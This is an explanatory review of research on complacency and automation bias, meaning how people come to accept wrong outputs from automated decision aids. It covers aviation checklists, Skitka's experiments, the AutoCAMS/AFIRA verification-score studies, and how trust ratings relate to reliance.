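# Complacency and commission errors in automated decision aids

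## What decision aids do and how people come to accept wrong outputs

A decision aid is an automated system that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses it or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to the person. Examples include cockpit warning systems, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, fault-diagnosis systems in process plants and car navigators. Most of their output is right, but people sometimes act on wrong output even when the evidence against it is within reach. Researchers first studied this behaviour in aviation, and later in process control, medicine and, most recently, work with language models. Much of their effort has gone into finding out whether people's trust in an aid, and how much they check it while it works well, predict who will accept a wrong output.

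During the 2003 Iraq war, crews operating the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), the operators followed the system's automated classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. Following an aid's wrong output is called a commission error. An accident like this leaves open questions such as how long the operators had, which displays they looked at and what they would have done without the system, which is why most of what researchers know about commission errors comes from simulators.

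### Two functions and two kinds of error

When pressure falls in a plant's cooling circuit, a fault-diagnosis system might sound an alarm, then display "leak in supply line" and recommend closing a valve. The alarm function indicates that something is wrong, and the diagnostic function indicates what is wrong. The operator can still check the flow, pressure and tank level readings, which would distinguish a leak from a blocked filter or a faulty sensor.

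Either function can fail while the other works, and the kind of failure determines which mistake the user can make by relying on the aid.

| Failure of the aid | Function at fault | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm: a fault occurs and the aid gives no alarm | Alarm | Omission error: the user does not act |
| False alarm: the aid gives an alarm and there is no fault | Alarm | Commission error: the user treats a fault that does not exist |
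| False diagnosis: the aid detects a real fault and names the wrong cause | Diagnostic | Commission error: the user applies the wrong remedy |

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid gave no alarm. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, link omission and commission errors to two terms from earlier work on warning systems. Compliance means acting because a warning came, and undue compliance produces commission errors. Reliance means not acting because no warning came, and undue reliance produces omission errors.

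Only someone who is already looking at the readings can catch a missed alarm, so guarding against one means sampling the raw data repeatedly while nothing seems to be happening. A diagnosis, even a false one, shows the operator exactly when to check and what to check for, but the operator still may not do it. Trust in the alarm function should therefore show in how often operators look at the readings between alarms, and trust in the diagnostic function in how much they look at after an alarm and before acting. Experimenters can count both, as they did in AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system used in the core experiments on this subject.

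### Two early experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested flight crews in a simulated engine emergency. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used one of two electronic versions. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the automated checklist advised crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. The wrong engine was shut down by 75% of crews with the automated checklist, compared with 25% of crews with the paper one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the 75% figure is for crews whose checklist was "auto-sensing", meaning that it registered the state of the aircraft by itself. Mosier and colleagues concluded that making a checklist more automatic can discourage crews from gathering information.

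A quarter of the crews in the paper group made the same mistake, so the scenario was hard even without an automated checklist. The automated checklist therefore accounts only for the difference between the groups, not the whole 75%.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then measured both kinds of error in the same people, in an experiment they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure most fully. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. For half of the students, an aid on the same screen announced these events and displayed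 the action to take. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events in eight trials, and gave a wrong directive at six others.

The experimenters told the students that the aid could miss events and give faulty directives, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. In a questionnaire afterwards, every student who had used the aid remembered that the other instruments were accurate. So when the aid and a gauge disagreed, anyone who compared them could tell that the gauge was right.

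On average, the aided students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), but individuals varied widely. One student followed none of them, while 23% followed all six. The aided students also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same events (3%) for students without an aid. The evidence on omission errors is firmer than the evidence on commission errors because both groups faced the same events, people could evidently notice them, and the difference was the presence of an aid. Commission errors have no such control, since a person without an aid has no directive to follow.

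In the experiment, Skitka's team recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked. The data therefore don't show whether a student who obeyed a wrong directive never glanced at the gauge or saw it and obeyed anyway. This gap shaped a good deal of later work.

For all that, the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students who did not. On the 88 events where it worked properly it brought about eleven extra correct responses, and on the twelve where it failed it cost about six. An aid can raise average performance and still produce errors that its users would not have made alone, and an evaluation that looks only at the average will miss them. The balance also depends on how often the aid fails. At the same rates of gain and loss, an aid that failed on roughly one event in five would have left these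 students no better off than having none. (They might of course have treated a worse aid with more suspicion, which would move that point.)

### Complacency, automation bias, misuse and trust

Complacency, the oldest term for this behaviour, comes from aviation. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, described it as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Nobody can observe a psychological state directly, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on what complacency is or how to measure it. They also report the engineering psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them when the fault often lies in the design of the automation. If a system rarely fails, an operator who seldom checks it may be dividing their time sensibly.

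A usable definition of complacency therefore needs a stated standard for how much checking is required. Here, complacency means checking an automated function less than that standard requires. If confirming a leak takes four readings and the operator opens only two before closing the valve, the operator is complacent about the diagnostic function, regardless of how they feel about the aid. Complacency does no damage as long as the aid is right, and it can go unnoticed for a very long time.

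According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), Mosier and Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996 for people's tendency to use an aid's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". That is, people take the output as a mental short cut instead of searching for and weighing information themselves. Two years later, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study in which airline pilots faced a false engine-fire message among other events, applied the term to the omission and commission errors that result from the short cut. Because the short cut usually gives the right answer, this report uses "automation bias" only for the short cut and calls the errors omission and commission errors.

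Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described three broader problems with how automation is used. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how it affects the people working with it. Disuse is relevant to commission errors because the obvious way to stop people from accepting too much is to make them suspicious, which also leads them to reject good advice.

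Trust is the hardest of these terms to define, because researchers have used it for a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it also depends on influences such as workload, the user's confidence in their own skill and the effort of switching the automation on or off. A pilot may trust an autopilot completely but have no time to engage it, and an overworked operator may accept a diagnosis they do not much trust because checking it would take too long. Because trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", as Lee and See put it, what users say about their trust should be kept separate from how much they check.

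Lee and See also ask how well trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Trust has high functional specificity if it follows the capabilities of individual functions, and low specificity if it reflects one general impression of the whole system. Suppose a driver's car navigator has always been right about traffic jams. That record is a good reason to believe the next jam warning but a weak reason to believe that the suggested detour is passable. A driver with low functional specificity will trust the detour because the warnings have been right. Similarly, perfect alarms from a fault-diagnosis system can lead users to trust its less reliable diagnoses. A single rating of trust in "the system" may therefore be little help in predicting which errors its user will make.

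### Why people go along with a wrong output

In 1996, Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people accept an aid's wrong outputs. People save effort where they can, and the aid offers a ready answer. They think the aid is more capable than they are and defer to it as they would to an expert. They also share responsibility with it and so work less hard, as members of a group do when a task belongs to everyone.

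Skitka's NASA report allows a rough test of these ideas, because the aided students filled in a questionnaire after the session. Those who said the aid had let them offload responsibility for the monitoring tasks had followed more wrong directives (a correlation of .66), as had those who believed it made their responses more accurate (.59). Both results fit the proposals about responsibility and superior ability. The evidence on effort is less clear. Students with the aid found the session just as difficult as students without it, said they had tried just as hard, and were no better at the joystick task. Any effort they saved by not watching the gauges did not show up in their ratings or their joystick performance.

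These correlations come from 39 students who answered after the fact, and they can run in either direction. Students who had caught the aid giving wrong directives would both follow fewer of them and think less of the aid afterwards. For example, students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer commission errors (−.44), although one sentence in Skitka's discussion states the relation the other way round. As a group, the students also underrated the aid, putting the accuracy of its directives at about 82% when it was 94%. People can therefore follow a system too readily while underrating it, so simple overestimation of the machine does not explain commission errors.

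Alberdi and colleagues found something similar in breast-cancer screening, where software marks areas of an X-ray image that a clinician may have overlooked. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them on others, and errors could increase even when readers said they mistrusted it. They suggest one way this could happen without trust in the ordinary sense. A reader working alone who sees a borderline feature might recall the patient to be safe. With the software, the same reader may wait for its prompts and find the feature a little less worrying when none appears.

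Timing seems to matter too. Dzindolet and colleagues had students decide whether a soldier was hidden in a briefly shown photograph of terrain. When students saw an aid's verdict before deciding, their probability of error was .27 if the aid was wrong and .13 if it was right, and this held whether the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In related experiments, students saw the aid's verdicts only after making their own decisions, then chose whether a reward would depend on their decisions or the aid's. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far superior, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues see this contrast as indirect support for the short-cut explanation, since an aid's answer can replace a person's search only if it comes first. The support is indirect because the tasks also differed. Some students answered with advice on the screen, while others chose afterwards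 whose decisions would determine a reward.

### The attention account

Complacency and automation bias had separate literatures for years because they were studied with different tasks. Researchers on complacency had people monitor an automated system while doing manual work, and treated not noticing when the automation failed as a lapse in monitoring. Researchers on automation bias gave people automated advice and studied the decisions they made. They explained flawed decisions by the short cuts and biases already known from the psychology of judgement.

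Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The operator checks the automated task's raw readings less and misses failures there. They argued that automation bias depends on similar processes, in which the user focuses on the aid's output and gives too little attention to whatever might contradict it. Personal characteristics, the situation and the properties of the automation all affect how people divide their attention, and each influences the others over time. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it.

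The proposal explains why the same person might commit both kinds of error, and it replaces a vague question about people's attitudes with one about what they look at. However, competition between tasks can't be the full explanation, since attention can evidently lapse without it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces.

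Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In what they call weak automation bias, the user follows the aid without consulting readily available evidence. In strong automation bias, the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. Lack of attention explains the weak form directly, but it explains the strong form only if a person can look at a reading without taking in what it means. Otherwise, the user understood the reading and decided that the aid was more likely to be right, so more checking would not have prevented the error.

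## How trust, checking and wrongful acceptance are measured

Unlike Skitka's experiment, the simulated life-support system AutoCAMS automatically records what a person looked at before accepting a wrong output. It can do this because it hides its readings until the operator asks for them.

### One fault in AutoCAMS

AutoCAMS grew out of a simulation that Robert Hockey and colleagues built to study how stress affects complex work. Five subsystems keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, temperature and other conditions in a simulated space cabin within a target range. They run by themselves until a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. The operator's main job is to find the fault and have it repaired.

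*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a task in which a master alarm comes on and the operator clicks an icon to confirm having noticed it. Together with the alarm, a decision aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking oxygen valve, and a list of actions. The list explains how to control the faulty subsystem by hand for the time being and which repair to order. The operator can open the maintenance menu, pick the repair that AFIRA recommends and send the order without checking the diagnosis.

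The repair takes 60 seconds. If the diagnosis was right, AFIRA then displays a success message, and the operator checks that all values are back in range and switches off the alarm. If it was wrong, the fault remains, and the operator has to keep the subsystem stable by hand until they find the real cause and order the right repair.

An operator who wants to check first can use the same information as someone working without the aid: tank levels, gas flows in different parts of the system, and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on the tank, flow meter or graph, and is hidden again after 10 seconds. One reading is rarely enough, because similar faults often differ only in how two values relate.

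Meanwhile, the operator has two side tasks. Every 60 seconds, the operator has to remember to record a value, such as the carbon dioxide level. A connection symbol also appears at unpredictable moments, once or twice a minute depending on the version, and the operator has to click on it as fast as possible. Both tasks compete with checking for the operator's visual attention and use of the mouse.

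An operator in an ordinary control room can glance at a gauge without leaving a record, but in AutoCAMS they must click to open each reading, and the system logs the click. The log shows which readings they opened and whether they did so before or after committing to a repair. Having to click makes the task somewhat less realistic, because a click takes more effort than a glance and nobody can notice a strange value out of the corner of their eye. People might therefore check less in AutoCAMS than they would with open gauges, or more deliberately, and the log can't be used to tell which.

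### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki rejected the practice of inferring complacency from missed failures, as earlier researchers had mostly done. Those researchers had argued that if people overlooked more failures of a reliable automated system than of an unreliable one, they must have stopped watching the reliable one properly.

Their objection goes beyond Moray's complaint about blaming operators. An operator who can look at only one display at a time will miss some events, even if they divide their attention as well as possible. If a gauge shows abnormal values for 10 seconds at a time and the operator checks it every 20 seconds, they will catch about half of them. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on what else needs watching, how often abnormal values occur and how much a miss matters. If the machine behind the gauge almost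 never fails while the other displays change constantly, checking the gauge rarely may be the best policy.

Measuring complacency requires a stated standard of checking. Moray called operators "eutactic" if they sample a display as often as the situation warrants. Operators who sample less often are complacent, and those who sample more often are sceptical.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson tried to calculate how often participants in a simulated flight should look at each task. Participants kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, managed the fuel in two tanks and watched four gauges. Automation usually corrected faults on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it did not. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that participants could look at most once per second. They gave each task a penalty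 that fell from 1, if a participant never looked at it, to 0, if the participant looked at nothing else. To find the values in between, they had people look at one task at a fixed rate, in time with a metronome, and recorded how well they did.

The total cost was lowest when a person looked at the joystick task about every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could maintain this schedule, because people also have to look at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson used it only as a standard for judging eye movements they had recorded in an earlier experiment. By this standard, participants with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring.

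Under this norm, the best sampling rate was practically the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of the faults or only 56.25%, although a machine that seldom fails ought to need less watching. This happened because Bagheri and Jamieson based the penalty on the share of automation failures that a participant missed, so missing all of them carried the same penalty however few there were. If they had used the number of missed failures instead, the best policy would have been to sample the reliable automation less often. Answering Moray and Inagaki requires a norm, and whether the answer is sound depends on the norm's assumptions.

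### The verification score

A norm is easier to set for checking a diagnosis than for watching a gauge, because the diagnosis itself determines which readings matter. Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey used this in another AutoCAMS experiment published in 2008, and the Berlin group kept the method in later work. They worked out from the task itself which readings an operator would have to see to confirm or refute each diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator actually opened between the alarm and the repair order:

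verification score = required readings opened before the repair order ÷ required readings

If a diagnosis needs four readings and the operator opens two of them, the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Opening none before sending the repair order scores 0, and opening all four scores 1. Repeat openings, irrelevant readings and readings opened after the order is sent do not raise the score.

The score does not depend on whether the diagnosis was correct. The operator who opened two of the four readings scores 0.5 even if AFIRA was right and the repair worked. This responds to Moray and Inagaki's objection, because researchers can tell that someone checked too little, by a stated norm, without waiting for something to go wrong.

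Researchers can also measure checking first and acceptance afterwards. Bahner and colleagues gave their participants 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid, AFIRA, detected and diagnosed the first nine correctly, and the verification scores come from those nine. It then gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and named the wrong cause for the fourteenth. The researchers could compare how people had checked while the aid was working with what they did when it gave a false diagnosis. If they had scored only the fourteenth fault, they would have learned how people behaved during the error but not whether that behaviour could have been predicted.

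Different ways of checking can produce the same average over nine faults. Someone who always opens two of the four readings has an average of 0.5, as does someone who checks every second diagnosis completely and accepts the rest without checking. The first person may never have enough information to reject a false diagnosis, while the second has an even chance of catching it.

### The other measures

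The verification score covers only the diagnostic function, and only what people do. The Berlin experiments used several other measures alongside it.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate between alarms | Readings opened per minute in the last 120 seconds before a fault | Checking of the alarm function |
| Verification score | Share of the required readings opened between alarm and repair order | Checking of the diagnostic function |
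| Verification time | Seconds from the alarm to the first repair order, right or wrong | Time spent before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis |
| Trust rating | Answer on a 10-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely" | What the user says about trusting the aid |
| Omission error | At a missed alarm, the user does not report a fault before a value leaves the outer limit of its range | Failure to notice a problem without an alarm |
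| Commission error | At a false diagnosis, the user sends the wrong repair order that the aid recommended | Acceptance of a wrong output |

Bahner and colleagues measured the click rate in the two minutes before each fault because no alarm is active then, so nothing on the screen prompts participants to check. Their two groups averaged about 14 and 19 clicks a minute. Unlike the verification score, the click rate has no norm, because nobody has worked out how many clicks a minute would be enough in AutoCAMS. The rate can show that one group checked less than another, but not that either checked too little. Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore still applies to claims that participants were complacent about the alarm function.

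Verification time is hard to interpret, though it is easy to record. A long interval between alarm and repair order may mean that the operator checked carefully, but it may also mean that the operator was slow to read the values, stopped to record the carbon dioxide level or was busy keeping the oxygen supply stable. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), people using the most automated of three aids ordered repairs sooner than those using the least automated one, yet overall they opened just as large a share of the necessary readings. Time alone would have suggested that they were more complacent about every diagnosis.

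To measure trust, Manzey and colleagues asked "How much did you trust in the assistance system AFIRA?" They placed this among 18 questions that also covered the oxygen, nitrogen and other subsystems and asked for estimates of their reliability. Anyone who noticed the study was about trust in the aid might have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted, or started checking more. Participants filled in the ratings before each 30-minute block and again at the end, so the researchers could follow changes in trust over the session.

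The question asks about AFIRA as a whole. Manzey and colleagues treat the answer as trust in the diagnostic function, but participants who had only ever seen AFIRA raise correct alarms and give one false diagnosis had to fold both experiences into one number. (Questionnaires about a person's general tendency towards complacency are something else again, as they don't refer to a particular aid at all.)

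A commission error is the simplest measure to record, since the participant either sends the wrong repair order or does not. The measure requires a comparison with people who have no aid, which Skitka's design could not provide. Manzey and colleagues had 14 people diagnose the same faults without AFIRA. For the fault that AFIRA misdiagnosed, 13 of the 14 found the true cause. In the three groups with an aid, 18 of 42 people followed the false diagnosis. The fault was evidently not too hard for people with this training, so most of those 18 errors must have had something to do with the aid.

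### How the choice of norm changes the finding

Any verification score depends on which readings count as required, and researchers in the same laboratory have defined these in more than one way. Bahner and colleagues counted all the readings relevant to a diagnosis as required. Their participants opened an average of 60% of these readings over the first nine faults.

Manzey and colleagues used a revised version of the task, called AutoCAMS 2.0, and calculated two scores. One was based on all relevant readings, meaning every reading that could help with the check. The other was based on the necessary readings, a smaller set just sufficient to settle the diagnosis beyond doubt. In the first of their two experiments, participants opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average.

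The 60% from 2008 and the 93.5% from 2012 have different denominators, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that the 2012 participants were more diligent. The first is a percentage of all relevant readings, and the second is a percentage of only the necessary ones. If a fault has five relevant readings, of which three are necessary, an operator who opens exactly those three scores 0.6 by the first norm and 1 by the second. We therefore can't tell from the 2008 average how many checks included every necessary reading.

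The experiments differed in other ways too. The 2012 participants had all passed a test on diagnosing faults and then spent 40 minutes diagnosing them by hand before they used AFIRA in the experiment. Their score for the hardest faults counted interventions in the system as well as readings, because two causes could produce the same values and operators could tell them apart only by intervening and watching the effect. The average score was 97.6% for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1% for the hardest ones, so a different mix of faults would have given a different average even if the same people had checked in the same way.

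The 2012 experiment allows a fairer comparison, because both scores describe the same clicks by the same people. Over three 40-minute blocks with the aid, the share of relevant readings that participants opened fell significantly, while the share of necessary readings stayed level. This change counts as growing complacency if participants are expected to open every relevant reading, but as learning what they could safely skip if they are expected to open only the necessary ones.

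Manzey and colleagues prefer the second interpretation and regard the change as an improvement in how people sampled information. This is convincing for AutoCAMS, since only nine faults can occur in that version and the participants knew them all. It is less clear for a real plant, where some faults will not be on anyone's list, and a reading that isn't needed to choose between known faults might be the one that shows that none of them fits.

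An average of 93.5% can still include many incomplete checks. If every fault needed three readings, it would correspond to one skipped reading in about every five faults. If the skipped reading is the one that separates the true cause from the one AFIRA named, an operator who scores 0.67 is no better protected than one who scores 0.

### One false diagnosis per person

The experiments measure each participant's acceptance with a single false diagnosis, usually at the end, because people behave differently once they have discovered that an aid can fail. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who had experienced no missed alarms in training overlooked the first one far more often than the second. A series of false diagnoses would mostly measure how people react to having been misled.

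The critical event has to be unexpected. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues told all participants to expect five 30-minute blocks, but ended the session after one block for half of them and after four for the rest. Participants could not tell that the last fault was coming, so they had no reason to check it more or less carefully.

When each participant sees only one false diagnosis, researchers learn little about how often that person would accept false diagnoses. Suppose one participant would accept one in three and another would accept nine in ten. If both accept the one they see, their results are identical. Skitka's students differed widely in how many wrong directives they followed, and a single event per person can't reveal that variation. Using a single event also limits how well any earlier measure can predict the error, because whether someone errs on one occasion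 depends partly on luck.

Small samples make this worse. Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure for detecting faults. Of the remaining 23, 17 (74%) followed the false diagnosis. A 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in a sample of this size, runs from about 54% to 87%. Only six people avoided the error, so any comparison between them and those who made it depends on those six.

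The three groups with an aid in the first 2012 experiment had 14 members each, so one person changes a group's error rate by seven percentage points. Six people followed the false diagnosis in one group, seven in another and five in the third. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for five out of 14 extends from about 16% to 61%. An experiment of this size might well miss that one aid is considerably riskier than another.

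Adding participants would narrow these intervals, but everyone in an experiment would still face the same false diagnosis. Some false diagnoses are presumably easier to recognize than others, for instance if they name a fault in the wrong part of the system. With only one, researchers can't tell whether participants tend to accept wrong diagnoses in general or just this one.

The error rates vary widely. In the other 2008 experiment, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 21% of participants followed the false diagnosis, compared with 74% in the one by Bahner and colleagues and 43% of those with an aid in the first 2012 experiment. Differences in training, software and faults could have contributed. In the experiment with the 74% rate, for example, the false diagnosis came after two missed alarms, so most participants had already seen AFIRA fail, which one might have expected to make them more cautious.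 None of these figures can be taken as the general rate at which people accept false diagnoses. Comparisons within an experiment are more informative because participants had the same task and the same critical fault.

The participants in these studies were engineering students. Manzey and colleagues consider them reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems, but are more concerned about how short the experiments are. Operators usually develop habits of trusting and checking an aid over months or years, and an experiment has to reproduce this in a few hours. A student who has seen 20 correct diagnoses in one day is a rather weak substitute for an operator who has seen thousands.

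### Attention and the cost of checking

A click shows only that a reading was on the screen, not that the operator read it or understood that it contradicted the diagnosis. In both the 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues and the 2012 experiments, some participants opened every reading they needed and still followed the false diagnosis. A perfect verification score can therefore come from real checking or from routinely clicking through the fields. To distinguish them, Manzey and colleagues looked at how long people spent on each reading and, in the second experiment, questioned them about the values immediately after their decision. Eye tracking would not have solved the problem, since people can also look straight at a value without taking it in.

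A low verification score is more trustworthy than a high one, because someone who never opened a reading cannot have used it, but opening a reading doesn't show that someone used it.

Low scores raise a different difficulty, the one Moray and Inagaki started from. The norm lists the readings that would settle a diagnosis, but leaves out what it costs to open them. While the operator checks, the fault continues, the oxygen level may drift further out of range, and the side tasks keep coming. In terms of costs and benefits, a check is worth making if

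p × L > c

where p is the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, L is the loss that the check would prevent and c is the cost of the check. In the first 2012 experiment, AFIRA gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a false one, so p was about 1 in 19. Suppose that a wrong repair order costs the operator an extra 60 seconds of work and nothing else. Then a check is worth at most 60 ÷ 19, or about three seconds, and it takes longer than that to open and compare three readings. An operator who cared only about saving time would have done better to accept every diagnosis, with a verification score of 0.

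This calculation makes not checking look more reasonable than it was. The participants did not know how often AFIRA would fail, and the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Anyone who checked less was not following instructions, whether or not it saved time. The loss in a real spacecraft would also be much greater than a minute's work. If a wrong repair could kill someone, a complete check would be worthwhile even with an aid that was wrong once in 10,000 cases.

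But many decision aids are used between these extremes, where a wrong output causes some trouble and checking takes time away from other work. There, an operator with a score of 0.8 may be complacent by the norm and still be using their time sensibly. Deciding whether they should check more requires estimates of p, L and c for that job, which the AutoCAMS experiments were not designed to provide.

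## Whether earlier trust predicts accepting a false diagnosis

In two AutoCAMS experiments published in 2008, the people who accepted a false diagnosis had been checking less than the others while the aid was still right. Self-reported trust, whether from a general questionnaire or a rating of the aid itself, has been a much poorer predictor of how people use the aid.

### Checking before the error

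Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage faults with AFIRA's help and recorded how thoroughly each person verified its diagnoses. When AFIRA named a wrong cause, five of them (21%) followed it. Looking back on the 2008 experiments, Manzey and colleagues write that the people who made this error had tended to accept diagnoses without verifying them properly. Only a minority made it after opening all the necessary readings. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that complacency can lead to commission errors but does not always do so, since people can skip readings and still avoid the error.

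Bahner and colleagues, whose experiment had the much higher error rate of 74%, measured how many of the relevant readings participants opened for the nine faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly at the start. Participants who later accepted the false diagnosis had opened 49% on average, compared with 89% for those who later rejected it. This estimate is rough because only six people rejected the diagnosis, but a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test result puts the difference between 19 and 61 percentage points.

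The gap did not change detectably between the first three faults and the last three, so there is no sign that the people who erred started out careful and became complacent as AFIRA kept giving correct diagnoses. They seem to have arrived with the habit or formed it while learning to use the aid, although 23 people are too few to rule out a gradual change.

(Published accounts of this error rate differ slightly. The original figure is 17 of 23 people, but Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives 18 of 24, and Manzey and colleagues give 75%, which is the same fraction. The later figures may include the participant whom the original excluded.)

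Earlier checking can predict the error only if people keep to their habits and those who skip the decisive reading have no other way to notice that the diagnosis is wrong. Both conditions seem to have been met here. On the fourteenth fault, about 80% of those who followed the false diagnosis had again skipped some of the readings they needed. The two earlier missed alarms evidently did not make them check the diagnoses properly.

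The test result corresponds to a correlation of about .65 between a person's earlier checking and whether they erred, which is large for this kind of research. However, guessing that everyone would accept the false diagnosis would have been right for 17 of the 23 participants. If each group's scores roughly followed a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages, at 69%, would have been right for about 19. The cut-off would mainly have helped to identify the careful people, finding about five of the six, while the blanket guess would have found none. Bahner and colleagues compared averages and did not test a cut-off on new participants. Predictions fitted to so few people after the event are usually less accurate for a new group.

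### The alarm function tells a different story

How much users checked one function did little to predict how much they checked the other. Bahner and colleagues found that participants who accepted the false diagnosis had opened readings between alarms as often as those who rejected it. An operator can therefore watch the tanks and flow meters closely all day and still accept the diagnosis without checking it when an alarm comes.

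People who followed the false diagnosis had made about as many omission errors at the two missed alarms as people who recognized it as false. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. They also had experimental evidence, since practice with one kind of failure had changed how people checked the function that failed but not how they checked other functions.

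If this is right, Lee and See's idea of functional specificity applies to behaviour too, and it makes little sense to call a person complacent without naming the function. It would also be a problem for a simple version of the attention account. If complacency were a general withdrawal of attention from whatever the machine handles, the same people should tend to make both errors.

But the comparison between individuals is weak evidence that the two errors are independent, because the experiment could have detected only a very strong link. Even if none of the six people who caught the false diagnosis had overlooked the first missed alarm, at least nine of the other 17 would have had to overlook it for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. A moderate tendency for the same people to make both errors would almost certainly have gone undetected.

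Earlier checking did not predict omission errors either. According to the published percentages, ten people overlooked the first missed alarm and eleven noticed it, with no detectable difference between the groups in either kind of earlier checking. One possible reason is that the click rate, which has no norm, does not record which readings an operator opens. Someone who looks at the oxygen tank 15 times a minute gets a high score but may still miss a fall in nitrogen pressure. It is therefore hard to tell whether checking matters less for omission errors or was just measured badly.

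### Complacency questionnaires

Well before the Berlin experiments, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tried to identify people prone to complacency by asking them about their attitudes. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes their Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in which people rate 20 statements on a five-point scale. Answers from 139 students fell into groups concerned with automation in general, confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and another 175 students gave similar results. One statement is that people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers, but a person can agree with that and still want to see the flow readings before ordering a repair.

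Attempts to link questionnaire answers to behaviour have had mixed results. In 1993, Singh and colleagues found that people with higher scores were worse at monitoring automation, but the correlation of −.42 appeared only among the high scorers. A correlation found in only one part of a sample could easily be due to chance. Bagheri and Jamieson found no link in 2004. Bailey and Scerbo found one in 2007, but only when they pooled two experiments. Pooling is a legitimate way to find a small effect, which is probably the most that these results support. Participants in these studies were watching for failures of an automated system, so the results have more to do with omission errors than with accepting false diagnoses.

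In a 2001 experiment, Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues divided 40 students at the median complacency score and had them monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Gawron reports that the high scorers were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at tracking, though, which was not automated. Complacency scores correlated at .71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs, and at .60 with one about proneness to boredom. The scale may therefore identify people whose attention wanders in general, who would presumably miss things with or without an automated aid.

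### What people say and what they do

People's ratings of trust in a particular aid have only weakly predicted their dependence on it. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 published correlations between trust ratings and dependence on automation, which meant switching it on or agreeing with it. The average was .15 (Patton's discussion gives .13), so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, with the highest coming from a sample of six people, and eight of the 25 were negative.

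Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise describe the average correlation between trust and dependence across people as "quite low". They also looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that greater reliability raised both trust and dependence, but raised trust ratings twice as fast. If a designer improves an aid, its users will probably trust it more and use it more, but the user who rates it highest isn't necessarily the one who depends on it most.

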